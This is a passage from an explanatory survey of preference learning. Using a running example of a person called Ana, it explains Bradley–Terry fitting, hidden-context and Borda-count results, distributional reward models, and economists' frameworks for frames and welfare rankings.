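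The movements take place on a simple map with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop. In one case, a character sets out for the café by the shortest route, passes a donut shop and goes in. Someone who only wanted a donut could have gone to the nearer branch. If the character knows the area and the branches are identical, the model produces two good explanations: either the character's choices are very noisy, or the character is naive and gave in to temptation. For the second explanation to hold, the character must value the café more than a donut, but not by enough to resist the temptation.

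Another character eats donuts on two trips and on a third takes a long detour that avoids the donut shop and ends at the café. A model that doesn't allow for time inconsistency infers that the character prefers donuts and treats the detour as noise. The full model, which does allow for it, gives a 59% probability that the character prefers the café.

Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with people's in three experiments:

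- They told 120 people that the character knew the area, and showed them two earlier trips that suggested a liking for the café. Participants gave their highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it.
- Another 71 people, without that background, wrote their own explanations of one of two trips. For each trip, the participants and the model had the same three top explanations. False beliefs and ordinary preferences ranked above time inconsistency. For instance, one participant suggested that the character had headed for the noodle shop and found it closed.
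- Fifty people saw the three trips with two donut meals, and 54% judged that the character preferred the café. The margin of error was seven points, so they may have been evenly split.

The experiments show that people don't judge what someone prefers only by what they choose most often, and that a model can reproduce some of their reasoning. They can't show that this reasoning is correct, because the characters are fictional and have no preferences to check it against. The researchers and their participants also brought similar normative assumptions to the task. Evans and colleagues list finding a standard other than human judgement as a priority.

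A person's mistakes can help the learner infer what they want, if the learner knows what kind of mistake they make. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a hole whatever their goals are, so their behaviour reveals nothing about those goals. An over-optimistic person risks the hole to reach the larger reward, which shows the learner where that reward is.

However, no list of known biases is complete. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, explore learning the biases from data. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an early attempt at this, in which a flexible planner starts out rational apart from random noise and then adjusts to fit a systematically irrational agent. This starting point is itself a normative assumption. *Future directions for ambitious value learning* notes that without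 such an assumption, the method would probably infer the opposite of what the person wants.

### Separating what people want from what they believe

A person's false beliefs can mislead a learner even when the person reasons well. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives an example in which someone wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly and compares two short stretches of movement. They prefer the one that goes left, away from the treasure, because they think a robot leaving the left edge of the map reappears on the right. If the learner knows this is false and assumes the person knows it too, it will infer that they value the left edge itself.

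Marklund and Van Roy propose scoring each stretch of behaviour by the rewards collected so far plus the person's own estimate of what will follow. They prove that a learner that fits both the rewards and the estimate can recover the right reward even when the estimate is wrong. The proof takes as axioms that a reward function represents the person's preferences and that the person judges each stretch by the future they imagine following it.

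*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) considers people who misjudge what they see. In a 2017 experiment, evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it looked like a grasp. A learner with an accurate model of their beliefs could attribute their approval to grasping rather than to the hand's actual position.

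In this theory, a person thinks in terms of features and likes each feature to some degree:

feedback = Σ (how strongly the person believes a feature is present) × (how much they like it)

The true value is calculated the same way, but with each feature's actual strength instead of the believed one. Suppose Ana gives 8 points to a photo of a café that she believes is quiet. The café is usually crowded, but the photographer came at dawn. An assistant that attributes her rating to the café's actual features will conclude that she likes crowds.

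Even with a correct model of her beliefs, the assistant may not be able to tell what she values. Suppose she believes that every café she rates is fully quiet and fully sunny, and she gives each one 8. Quiet may add 8 points and sun none, or each may add 4, so the assistant can't tell how she would rate a quiet café with no sun. One rating of a café that she believes to be quiet and sunless would show which is right. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears when the combinations of features a person believes they have seen are varied enough to account for all those that can occur.

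The main difficulty is that nobody has a list of the features a person thinks in. Lang and Forré show that a broader model can replace the exact one if it can represent everything the exact one could, and they suggest building it from large general-purpose AI models. Their work is theoretical, and they call this suggestion preliminary.

### People who are still finding out what they like

Ana joins a film service and tries romances and documentaries before she discovers that she likes thrillers best. She learns how much she enjoys each film by watching it, but the service sees only what she picks. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer about a person's preferences from the choices they make while still learning what they like.

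One version assumes only that Ana is a *no-regret* learner, meaning that the average enjoyment she loses per film by not always choosing her best genre shrinks to zero over time. The service can then find her favourite by guessing that it is whichever genre she chose last. If genres score between 0 and 1, following these guesses loses at most 1 more in total enjoyment than Ana's own choices do.

A person's choices are only guaranteed to reveal their favourite option. Suppose Ana only ever picks thrillers on a film service. She may find all other genres worthless, or she may like them just as much. Both possibilities fit her choices however many films she watches, so those choices wouldn't show what to offer her if the service ran out of thrillers.

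The service has a better chance of learning Ana's tastes if she keeps sampling other genres in the Boltzmann pattern while her estimates of how much she enjoys each one become accurate. It can then infer how much she likes each genre, up to a constant, from the share of films she picks from it, and its average error falls towards zero. This guarantee is weaker if she hardly ever picks some genre. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the Boltzmann pattern doesn't describe real people well, since following it perfectly would require knowing the exact value of every option.

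### Hidden answers and missing answers

A new film viewer resembles Ana with her first oyster, because there is something for her to discover. The proof requires this, since a learner cannot converge on a reward function that does not exist. Armstrong and Mindermann likewise begin with a person who has a reward function and show that behaviour does not reveal it. Their result therefore cannot show that Ana has no utility function. (Whether anyone has true values of this kind is a separate dispute.)

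If the assistant can assume that she answers honestly, one question will settle which seat she wants on a flight. But even if it knew everything it could learn about the two job offers, including which one she would accept if she had to and a correct account of all her biases, it would find no ranking, because she has none. A method that considers only utility functions will return a ranking anyway, because the assumptions that make inference possible guarantee a definite result. That ranking may well favour whichever job she accepted.

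Armstrong also describes a pessimistic case in which preferences, beliefs and biases are not well defined or cleanly separate. He argues that anchoring, the effect in the social security number example, is formally very close to a taste preference. Suppose Ana enjoys a wine more after seeing a high price beside it. If nothing about her determines whether that is a bias or part of her taste, a more intelligent assistant would not find the answer either.

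## Learning one score and treating variation as noise or uncertainty

The usual way to learn what Ana wants is to give each option one number and treat anything the numbers don't predict as noise. A more cautious version keeps a posterior over possible sets of numbers. Both assume that her answers come from a single utility function.

### Fitting scores to comparisons

In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry described the model that most preference learning still uses. It is the Boltzmann formula with β set to 1 and a fitted score r in place of the utility:

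P(A over B) = e<sup>r(A)</sup> / (e<sup>r(A)</sup> + e<sup>r(B)</sup>)

*Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (2025) uses the version for longer menus, in which the probability of choosing an option is e<sup>r</sup> for that option divided by the sum of e<sup>r</sup> over all options on the menu.

The difference between two scores is the logarithm of the odds. If Ana picks dinner over a film three times in four, the odds are 3 to 1 and the difference is ln 3, or about 1.1.

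Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded answers most probable. Suppose Ana has picked dinner 15 times and the film 5 times. With equal scores, that sequence of answers has a probability of about one in a million. Scoring dinner 1.1 higher than the film makes the sequence about 14 times as probable. Scoring it 3 higher makes the sequence less probable than equal scores do, because Ana would then pick the film only about once in 21 times. Developers of large reward models fit scores in the same way, but they use a neural network that computes the score from the text, so the network can also score responses that nobody has compared.

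With three options, the scores have to fit several records at once. If dinner beats the film by 3 to 1 and the film beats a concert by 3 to 1, the model predicts that dinner will beat the concert by 9 to 1. If Ana's actual record for dinner against the concert is 2 to 1, no scores fit all three pairs. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that the method then finds the scores whose predicted probabilities come closest to the real ones, with more weight on pairs that appear more often. The scores therefore depend partly on which questions the assistant asked.

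### Keeping a posterior over scores

Ordinary fitting returns one set of scores, however few answers it uses. A Bayesian learner starts with a *prior*, the probabilities it assigns to possible scores before seeing any data, and revises those probabilities after each answer. In *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022), a flight-booking system learns how much a user cares about features such as price and carrier. After each request, it multiplies its current probabilities by what the new request suggests, then rescales them to add up to 1.

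Suppose Ana's assistant considers three possibilities: quiet cafés are 2 points better for her, lively ones are 2 points better, or the two are equal. It gives each a probability of one third. After she picks a quiet café once, "quiet is better" rises to 59%, "equal" stays at 33% and "lively is better" falls to 8%. Once she has picked each kind ten times, "equal" reaches 99.97%. The assistant is then almost certain that she has no preference, even if she always chose quiet cafés on workdays and lively ones at weekends.

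Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, prove that as comparisons accumulate, the posterior narrows to the single set of weights and single noise level that best predict the person's choices within the assumed model, even if that model is wrong. A narrow posterior therefore shows that the data have identified these values, but the model may still misdescribe the person.

The theorem also requires enough variety in the comparisons. If the stories Ana compares differ in length but are all equally funny, her choices don't directly show how much she values humour, no matter how many such comparisons she makes.

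Shen and colleagues apply the method to personalising text generators. Their story-writing system starts with 16 models, each trained to do well on one measure of quality. It infers how much a user cares about each measure and blends the models in those proportions. After 100 choices, users preferred their own blend to an equal blend in 64.3% of decided comparisons. The figures were 77.1% for image captions and 91.7% for summaries of radiology reports.

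Language models simulated almost all of these users. The researchers also discarded ties and any choice that changed when they swapped the order of the two outputs, which removed some of the ambiguity a real user would bring. The posterior did not always lead to better outputs. For the radiology summaries, users preferred the blend from ordinary fitting about 72% of the time with 100 choices.

The posterior is supposed to show how much remains unknown. In simulations that matched the model's assumptions, its 90% ranges contained the true value about 89% of the time after 10 or 25 comparisons. But ranges based on the prior alone were about as wide and contained the true value about as often, so those few comparisons had added little information about the user.

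A chatbot that adapts to its user may not keep such probabilities. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026) notes that language models often fail to infer a user's preferences without special training. Training can make a model act like a Bayesian learner, but that doesn't prove it computes beliefs and expected utilities internally, since many different beliefs lead to the same action.

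### What a 50–50 record can mean

Suppose Ana has chosen each of two options ten times. The fitted scores are equal, whatever the reason for her choices.

| Why the record is 50–50 | What would serve Ana | What equal scores recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Two cafés are nearly identical | Either | Either |
| She wants quiet on workdays and company at weekends, and half the choices fell on each | The one that suits the day | Either, on any day |
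| She can't rank two job offers | Leaving the choice to her | Either, or whichever adds a slightly higher salary |
| One insurance policy is much better, but only in the small print | The better policy | Either |

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) makes the distinction behind the insurance case. A comparison can be hard because the options are close in value or because the person can't easily see an important difference. Standard fitting treats both as a small difference in value.

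Adding a third option can sometimes help show whether someone who chooses x and y equally often finds them equally good or can't compare them. *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice* (Ok and Tserenjigmid, 2022) compares two people with this 50–50 split. The first always picks either x or y over a third option, z, which fits someone who finds x and y equally good. The second always picks y over z but chooses x and z equally often. If this person's even splits meant that the options were equally good, y and z would have to be equally good too, yet this person always picks y over z. More plausibly, they can't compare x with either y or z.

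Ana's job offers can produce this second pattern. Here x is the job abroad, y is the job near her parents, and z is the job near her parents at slightly lower pay. If the assistant asks about each pair equally often, the best-fitting scores put the job abroad halfway between the two versions of the job near her parents. These scores predict that she will pick the better-paid version over the job abroad 68% of the time, but she picks it half the time.

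This test is fragile because it considers only whether a person ever picks an option, not how often. If Ana once picked the lower-paid version by mistake, her record would fit indifference among all three. Ok and Tserenjigmid say that passing the test doesn't prove indifference. In their example, a person who picks x over y 99% of the time passes but probably prefers x.

*Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) quotes a 1959 warning from Donald Davidson and Jacob Marschak that treating every inconsistency as indifference would probably make indifference "all-pervasive". However, *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) describes an experiment that let people choose more than one option, used those choices to recover their rankings, and found that real ties between different options were common.

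Asking for a favourite among three options can also expose a hidden context. Suppose Ana ranks a library café first, a bistro second and a bar third on workdays, and reverses the order at weekends. If half the questions are asked on workdays and half at weekends, she will choose each place in any pair half the time. The model therefore gives all three places equal scores and predicts that, when offered all three, she will choose each a third of the time. She would actually choose the library café half the time, the bar half the time and the bistro never.

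Researchers have proved general versions of this point. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) shows that comparisons of two options can't reveal how the values of different options rise and fall together, but choices of the best of three can. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that finding groups of annotators with different tastes similarly requires rankings of at least three responses. The same problem would arise with Ana if she ranked the options differently in each mood.

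Even methods designed for ambiguity may aim for a 50–50 prediction. Pan, Yu and colleagues' *FGD-Align* separates one person's uncertainty from disagreement within a group and from conflict between criteria such as honesty and harmlessness. It records each judgement as a range, so a "tie" becomes 0.4 to 0.6 with 0.5 in the middle. But on contested pairs, a model scores highest on the paper's measure of success by predicting exactly 50%. The data also pool judgements from several annotators.

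### Why comparisons do not recover average utility

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that when what Ana wants depends on a context missing from the data, the fitted scores rank options by their *Borda count* rather than by how much she values each option on average. An option's Borda count here is the average probability that Ana picks it over the other options.

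The proof relies on the fact that, at the best fit, the number of wins the model predicts for each option equals the number it actually has, ignoring a small correction that keeps scores from growing without limit. If an option had more wins than predicted, raising its score would improve the fit. Since a higher score always means more predicted wins, options with more wins get higher scores.

Suppose a concert is worth 10 to Ana one evening in three and 0 otherwise, while a quiet dinner is always worth 1. Ana always picks whichever is worth more that evening, but her assistant doesn't know what distinguishes the evenings.

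| | Concert | Dinner |
|---|---|---|
| Value on one evening in three | 10 | 1 |
| Value on the other two | 0 | 1 |
| Average value | 3.33 | 1 |
| Share of comparisons won | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Dinner wins by 2 to 1, so its fitted score is higher by ln 2, or about 0.69. An assistant that follows the scores will book dinner every evening and give Ana an average of 1, although booking the concert every evening would give her 3.33. (Knowing which evening was which would raise that to 4, but the assistant would need the missing context.)

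A better way of processing these comparisons wouldn't solve the problem, because each comparison records which option was better on that occasion but not by how much. If the concert were worth only 2 on the good evenings, its average would be 0.67, less than dinner's, yet Ana would give the same answers. The assistant can't tell the two cases apart, so any rule that ranks the options correctly in one will get the other wrong. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data.

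The Borda count also depends on which other options are included. Suppose the assistant asks equally often about all pairs of four options: the concert, dinner, a play and a museum. The play and the museum are always worth 5. The concert beats each of the other three on a third of evenings, so it wins a third of its comparisons. Dinner beats the concert two times in three but never beats the play or the museum, so it wins only two ninths of its comparisons. The concert now gets the higher score, though nothing about the concert or dinner has changed.

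The theorem assumes unlimited data, an equal chance of comparing each pair of options, and a scoring function that can give each option any value. Developers have limited data and must use functions that generalise across prompts, so *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) treats the Borda result as a limit that real reward models only approximate.

Fitted scores still rank options by their average value if hidden context shifts each option's value independently, by random amounts drawn from the same distribution. Ordinary noise may meet this condition, but Ana's example doesn't, because the concert's value varies widely while dinner's stays constant.

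Most examples in the original work are about groups. One describes a college-advice chatbot that learns to leave out information about grants because most of its users are well off. But the theorem doesn't depend on where the hidden context comes from, and Siththaranjan and colleagues list the day of the week as a possible source.

Attention can distort the scores in a similar way. Xing assumes that the log odds of a choice are the person's default leaning plus the product of the true difference in value and the attention the person gives to that difference. Suppose three insurance policies, A, B and C, are worth 2, 1 and 0 to Ana. She can easily see that B is better than C, but the advantages of A are in the small print. She picks A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% and B over C 88%. A is the best policy and wins both of its comparisons, but B gets the highest score because she picks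 it 64% of the time on average, compared with 60% for A.

Xing proves that comparisons alone can't separate value, attention and default leanings, because any set of values could produce the same answers when combined with some set of default leanings. More comparisons won't help, and a prior helps only if it adds information about attention or defaults. If the assistant knew how attention worked, Ana's answers would carry some information, but halving her attention would still quadruple the number of answers it needed. Xing finds signs of this distortion in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, but those votes come from many people, so they don't show that attention distorts any one person's record.

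### Predicting a mean and a spread

Another approach lets an option's value vary. Siththaranjan and colleagues call it *distributional preference learning*. In one version, the model predicts a mean μ and a spread σ for each option and assumes that its value follows a bell curve. Then

P(A over B) = Φ((μ<sub>A</sub> − μ<sub>B</sub>) / √(σ<sub>A</sub>² + σ<sub>B</sub>²))

where Φ turns a number into a probability, with 0 giving 50% and 1 giving 84%. Another version divides the range of values into steps and predicts a probability for each. Bradley–Terry belongs to the same family: *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives it as a special case of a model that predicts a range of scores for each response.

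The spread represents how much an option's value changes, so it doesn't necessarily shrink as the assistant gathers data. The width of a posterior normally does, because it represents how much the assistant has yet to learn. For example, an assistant could have plenty of evidence that the value of a concert varies, or very little evidence about a dinner whose value never changes.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on a dataset in which half the comparisons judged helpfulness and half judged harmlessness. They hid the criterion from the model, then measured how much of the variation in value the visible text explained. The share was 89% for the helpfulness data alone, 77% for the harmlessness data alone and 53% for the two combined. The lower share for the combined data showed that the model was missing relevant information.

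On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful response 25% of the time. When scoring each response by a pessimistic estimate near the bottom of its range, the bell-curve version did so 20% of the time and the version with steps 13%. These results again come from pooled annotators. A wide spread can indicate that an assistant is missing something, but not what it is missing.

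A bell curve would not solve the problem with Ana's concert either. Given the concert's true mean of 3.33 and true spread of about 4.7, the model would predict that she picks the concert over dinner 69% of the time, but she picks it only 33% of the time. With bell curves, the option with the higher mean always wins more than half the comparisons, so to fit her record the model has to give the concert a lower mean than dinner. The version with steps could represent a concert worth either 10 or 0, but her answers would fit a concert worth 2 or 0 just as well.

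Even when the bell curve is right, comparisons don't determine its scale. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove that predicted choices stay the same if you add the same amount to every mean, or multiply every mean and spread by the same positive number. Suppose two options have means of 3 and 1 and spreads of 1.2 and 1.6. The formula gives Φ(2/2), or 84%. Doubling all four numbers gives Φ(4/4), also 84%. The assistant can still rank the options, but it can't tell whether a spread of 2 is large or small, or whether the best option is good enough to justify interrupting Ana.

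Absolute judgements can fix the scale. Fang and colleagues add two thresholds, or *anchors*, τ₁ and τ₂, and record how often an option's value reaches each one. If z₁ and z₂ are the numbers that Φ turns into those two frequencies, then

σ = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + σz₁

Say Ana's assistant sets "worth leaving home for" at 1 and "one of the best evenings this month" at 5. A comedy night reaches the lower threshold 84% of the time and the higher one 16%, so z₁ is 1 and z₂ is −1. The spread is (5 − 1)/2 = 2 and the mean is 1 + 2 × 1 = 3.

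The calculation works only if values follow a bell curve and the thresholds stay fixed. Ana's concert reaches both thresholds on the same third of evenings, so z₁ equals z₂ and the formula divides by zero. If her threshold for leaving home rises when she is tired, her answers will mix changes in that threshold with changes in the evening's value.

Fang and colleagues have not tested the method on one person's changing preferences. Their four datasets pool the judgements of several annotators or AI judges, so a wide spread mostly reflects disagreement between judges. The threshold labels come from another reward model or from language models acting as judges, not from the annotators. With one dataset, anchors raised accuracy on a standard test from 73.2% to as much as 82.1%. But the labels also gave the model the opinions of other AI systems, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came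 from fixing the scale.

### Ignorance of an answer and lack of one

A posterior works well when an answer exists and the assistant doesn't know it, as with Ana's plane seat. Some reward models output a rough version of this uncertainty. The one in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) gives each response a utility score and a second score for how much evidence supports the first. The second score helps distinguish a 50% prediction based on almost no evidence from one based on many answers, but it doesn't show whether the 50% comes from a real tie, a missing context, or a pair the person can't rank.

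A posterior can represent preferences that depend on the day if the possible utility functions take the day into account. The job offers are harder to represent, because every utility function either ranks them or makes them equal. Suppose the assistant gives a 50% chance to each of two utility functions, one that puts the job abroad 5 points ahead and one that puts the job at home 5 points ahead. This resembles Ana's indecision in one way, since a small pay rise at either job would not reverse the ranking in either function. But the two jobs have the same expected value, so the assistant would recommend whichever job offered the rise. It would also expect that learning more about Ana could reveal which job she prefers, even though she has no such preference.

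If the assistant keeps asking and Ana keeps alternating, the posterior moves towards a tie, and the small rise becomes a reason for her to prefer that job too. Adding a spread doesn't help, because the model then assumes that one job is better for her on each occasion, though which one can change. The assistant could represent her lack of a ranking by keeping both functions and treating them as standards she holds at the same time, as in models that give each option a vector of utilities.

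## Making preferences depend on context

Ana's choices between quiet and lively cafés look contradictory only if her assistant ignores the day. The assistant can account for the day by replacing the utility function u(option) with u(option, context), which can give the same café different numbers on different days.

| | Workday | Weekend |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet café | 10 | 3 |
| Lively café | 4 | 8 |

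When the assistant knows which column applies, it picks the café with the higher number. When it doesn't, it averages over the possible contexts:

value of an option = Σ P(context) × u(option, context)

Suppose a public holiday falls on a Wednesday, and the assistant estimates a 40% chance that Ana will spend it working. The quiet café has an expected value of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 = 5.8, and the lively one has an expected value of 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 8 = 6.4, so the assistant books the lively one.

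The holiday also shows that the assistant has to choose what counts as context. One function might depend on the day of the week and another on whether Ana has work. Both fit every ordinary week, but they give opposite results for a Wednesday off. The assistant cannot avoid this choice by recording everything. Ten yes-or-no features of a situation make 1,024 combinations, far more than Ana's bookings will ever cover, so the assistant has to assume that most features make no difference.

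### Contexts that give a reason and contexts that don't

Ana takes an umbrella when it rains and leaves it at home when it is dry. Rain changes what the umbrella does for her, so it gives her a reason to choose differently. The wording of a question can also change her choice, even though it doesn't change what she gets. She might accept a flight described as "on time four days in five" and reject the same flight described as "late one day in five".

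Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, use the term *frame* for information that affects a choice but is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options. Their examples include the order of candidates on a ballot and an online shop's default option. They contrast these with a matchmaker choosing a man for a particular woman. The woman's identity affects the matchmaker's choice, but it isn't a frame because it also affects how good the match would be.

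Someone still has to decide what is relevant. In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (working paper 2008, journal article 2009), Bernheim and Rangel suggest considering what would change if somebody else made the decision. A planner who has to give a person a red car or a green one can sensibly ask which the person would choose, because the colour stays the same whoever chooses. The order of a list of cafés, by contrast, is a feature of Ana's choosing and not of the café, because she reads no list when the assistant picks for her. Bernheim and Rangel call such features *ancillary conditions*.

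The same feature can affect how much a person values an option or only which option they choose. Suppose Ana orders Friday's dinner on Tuesday, while she is hungry. Her hunger on Tuesday affects only what she orders, while her hunger on Friday will affect how much she enjoys the dinner and therefore its value to her.

A high price beside a glass of wine is harder to classify, because it may affect both Ana's choice and her enjoyment. Bernheim and Rangel's test treats anything that is even partly a feature of the act of choosing as an ancillary condition, so it would leave out the extra enjoyment. *Decisions with Endogenous Frames* disputes the idea that frames can be set aside and argues that they matter for welfare. Bernheim and Rangel accept that analysts may draw the line in different places, and they designed their method to work wherever analysts draw it.

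### When every detail counts as context

The economist Amartya Sen describes a dinner guest who takes an apple when there are two in the bowl but leaves the last one. The guest's choices seem inconsistent if the options are described as "an apple" and "no apple", but they make sense as politeness if "taking the last apple" is a separate option. A learner should use the more detailed description because it captures the reason for the choice.

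The philosopher John Broome describes a character, Maurice, who would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, and would rather stay at home than visit Rome, but would rather go mountaineering than stay at home. These preferences form a circle, which transitivity forbids. Maurice can reply that staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering but not when it is Rome. Staying at home then counts as two different options, and the circle disappears. Broome objects that if people may divide options like this whenever they want, no preferences can violate transitivity.

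The same trick works for any record of choices. Let the context include every detail of the situation, and define

u(option, context) = 1 if the person chose that option in that context, and 0 otherwise

Every choice Ana has made now maximizes her utility, including the times she tapped the wrong button. The function is also useless, because no situation recurs in every detail. It assigns a value to the quiet café at 12:40 on a drizzly Tuesday when the table by the door was free, but none to the same café on Wednesday. Bernheim and Rangel limit what counts as part of an option for the same reason. Otherwise, each option would appear in only one decision, and past choices would offer little guidance.

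An engineer could remove the drizzle and the table by the door by keeping only the details that help to predict new choices, but this wouldn't remove frames. If Ana usually takes whichever café comes first on the list, list position will predict her choices very well. An assistant that treated position as something she values would conclude that moving a café to the top of the list makes it better for her.

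Broome proposes counting two outcomes as different only if the difference makes it rational to prefer one of them. This rule would treat the last apple as different from an ordinary one and ignore an option's position in a list. But it requires a standard of what is rational to care about, which the learner cannot get from Ana's choices. Defenders of standard decision theory can reply that the theory starts from a description of the options that is assumed to include everything relevant to the person. This defends the theory against Broome's objection, but the learner still has to find that description.

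Descriptions can also differ from person to person. In a separate essay on revealed preference, Rubinstein and Salant point out that one person may think of a red triangle as a triangle and another as a red object. Ana may see a café as "somewhere near the office" when her assistant has filed it under "quiet". If the office moves, the assistant will keep recommending a café she no longer has a reason to visit.

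### Ranking options only where the contexts agree

Even after someone has decided which features belong to the options, a person's choices can still conflict across the remaining contexts. Bernheim and Rangel propose ranking x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the context and the other options.

Suppose Ana's assistant asks her questions on Sunday to plan her Thursday evening. She would answer some of them differently on Thursday afternoon.

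| Options on offer | Choice on Sunday | Choice on Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| Swim or film | Swim | Film |
| Swim or quiz | Swim | Swim |
| Film or quiz | Film | Film |
| Swim, film or quiz | Swim | Film |

Ana never chooses the quiz when either of the others is available, so both rank above it. She sometimes chooses the swim over the film and sometimes the reverse, so the rule leaves those two unranked. The assistant can drop the quiz but has no basis for choosing between the other two. Unlike with her job offers, which she finds incomparable, Ana has a clear preference between the swim and the film on each day, but her preferences on different days conflict.

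The rule can also leave an item unranked against a range of prices. Suppose Ana will pay up to $8 for a glass of wine after seeing a low number and up to $14 after seeing a high one. The wine ranks above $7 and below $15, but it has no ranking against $10. An assistant can reach this result without deciding whether the number biased her or which price reflects her real taste. The unranked range shrinks as such effects get smaller, and Bernheim and Rangel prove that the rule approaches an ordinary utility ranking.

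They also prove that the rule can never rank options in a circle. If it did, every option in the circle would be ruled out by another, so Ana could choose nothing from a menu of only those options, but she does choose something. The argument depends on knowing what she would choose from larger menus as well as from pairs. Ten options make 45 pairs but 1,013 menus of two or more, so in practice the assistant would have to predict most of her choices with a model.

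When Ana chooses an option in one of the contexts that count, the rule never ranks another available option above it. If she picks the film on Thursday, nothing on that menu ranks above the film. Any rule that ranked more pairs would lose this property, because it would have to rank some option x above an option y that she sometimes chooses when x is available.

This strictness makes the rule sensitive to mistakes. If Ana once picks the quiz by accident when all three options are available, the quiz no longer ranks below either of the others. Most people in the kidney experiments changed at least one answer when they saw the same pairs again, so occasional lapses would leave many pairs unranked if "never" were applied literally. A learner would first have to separate lapses from the effects of context, which requires an assumption about noise.

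### Why discarding choices takes a judgement

An assistant can rank more options if it ignores some of Ana's choices. Ignoring Thursday's puts the swim above the film, and ignoring Sunday's does the reverse. Either ranking could be justified, because on Sunday Ana is far enough from the decision to resist temptation, but on Thursday she knows how tired she is. Bernheim and Rangel discuss the same conflict and conclude that patterns of choice alone cannot settle it.

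They are more willing to discard choices in which the person misunderstood the options. Their example is American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left, although they know that traffic comes from the right. If Ana chose the film because she misread the starting time, she misunderstood her options, and the assistant could find this out by checking what she had read. Facts about attention and memory help here because almost everyone agrees that a choice based on a misreading shouldn't count. But Ana understood her options on both Sunday and Thursday, so such facts don't help her assistant decide which day's preference to follow.

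Bernheim and Rangel consider several other ways to decide which choices to keep:

- The assistant could ask Ana which of her two choices should count. But she has to answer at some particular time. If she answers on Sunday, she does so from the same distance as when she chose the swim.
- It could follow the majority of contexts. But then the result depends on how it counts them. Asking her again on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday might add three votes for the swim, although all three come from the same perspective. A rare context may also be the one in which she thinks most clearly.
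- It could keep the choices that are consistent with one another. But Sunday's choices are consistent among themselves, and so are Thursday's. Any single choice is consistent on its own.

Each method therefore depends on a view about which of Ana's choices deserve more weight. Bernheim and Rangel would rather analysts state this view openly than build it into a claim about her "true" preferences.

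### Keeping track of the frame

Salant and Rubinstein independently developed a similar framework. They write a choice as c(A, f), where A is the set of options and f is the frame, and they rank x above y if the person chooses x from that pair in every frame. Because this rule uses only choices between pairs, it can rank options that Bernheim and Rangel's rule leaves unranked, but it can also produce cycles. Suppose Ana picks a swim over a film, a film over a quiz and a quiz over a swim, but picks the swim when all three are available. The pairwise rule ranks the three activities in a cycle. Bernheim and Rangel's rule leaves the swim and the quiz unranked, because she has chosen each when the other was available.

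The two rules agree if the frame only changes which complete ranking the person has in mind and any menu can appear in any frame. Both rules then rank one option above another only when all the rankings do. The resulting preferences can't form a circle, because if Ana ranks a swim above a film and a film above a quiz in every frame, she also ranks a swim above a quiz in every frame.

Salant and Rubinstein are mainly concerned with what an observer loses by recording choices without their frames. In one of their examples, a person goes down a list and takes the first option that is good enough. Suppose Ana books cafés this way, and "good enough" means a score of at least 6. Given one café that scores 7 and another that scores 10, she will book whichever is listed first. To an observer who doesn't know the list order, her choices would seem contradictory or suggest that she likes the cafés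 equally. An assistant that knew the order could work out how she chooses and recognise that the two cafés might differ a great deal in value. Salant and Rubinstein also have reservations about treating choices as a measure of well-being, which they regard as a separate concept.

### Language models that infer the context before scoring

Economists usually assume that someone has listed the contexts, but a chatbot has to infer them from a request that may mention very little. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) have a model first infer the context and then score each response given that context. They borrow a distinction from Sen, who called a value judgement "basic" if it is supposed to hold in all conceivable circumstances. Many, perhaps most, of the comparisons annotators make are not basic. For instance, the better answer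 to a medical question may depend on whether the user is a doctor.

Splitting the task also splits the error. When there is one true context, Pitis and colleagues prove that

total error ≤ error in the true context + gap between the model's estimates for the true context and the inferred one

Suppose that on workdays a quiet café is 6 points better for Ana than a lively one. The model estimates that it is 5 points better on workdays and 4 points worse at weekends. If the model correctly infers that today is a workday, its error is 1 point. If it mistakenly infers that today is a weekend, its estimate is −4 and its error is 10 points, 9 of which come from the wrong context.

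A more detailed context makes responses easier to score but is harder to infer. In an extreme case described by Pitis and colleagues, the context is just "the preferred response is B". Scoring is then trivial, but inferring the context is as hard as writing the right answer. This is the practical counterpart of Broome's objection, since when a context fits every choice perfectly, all the difficulty lies in inferring it.

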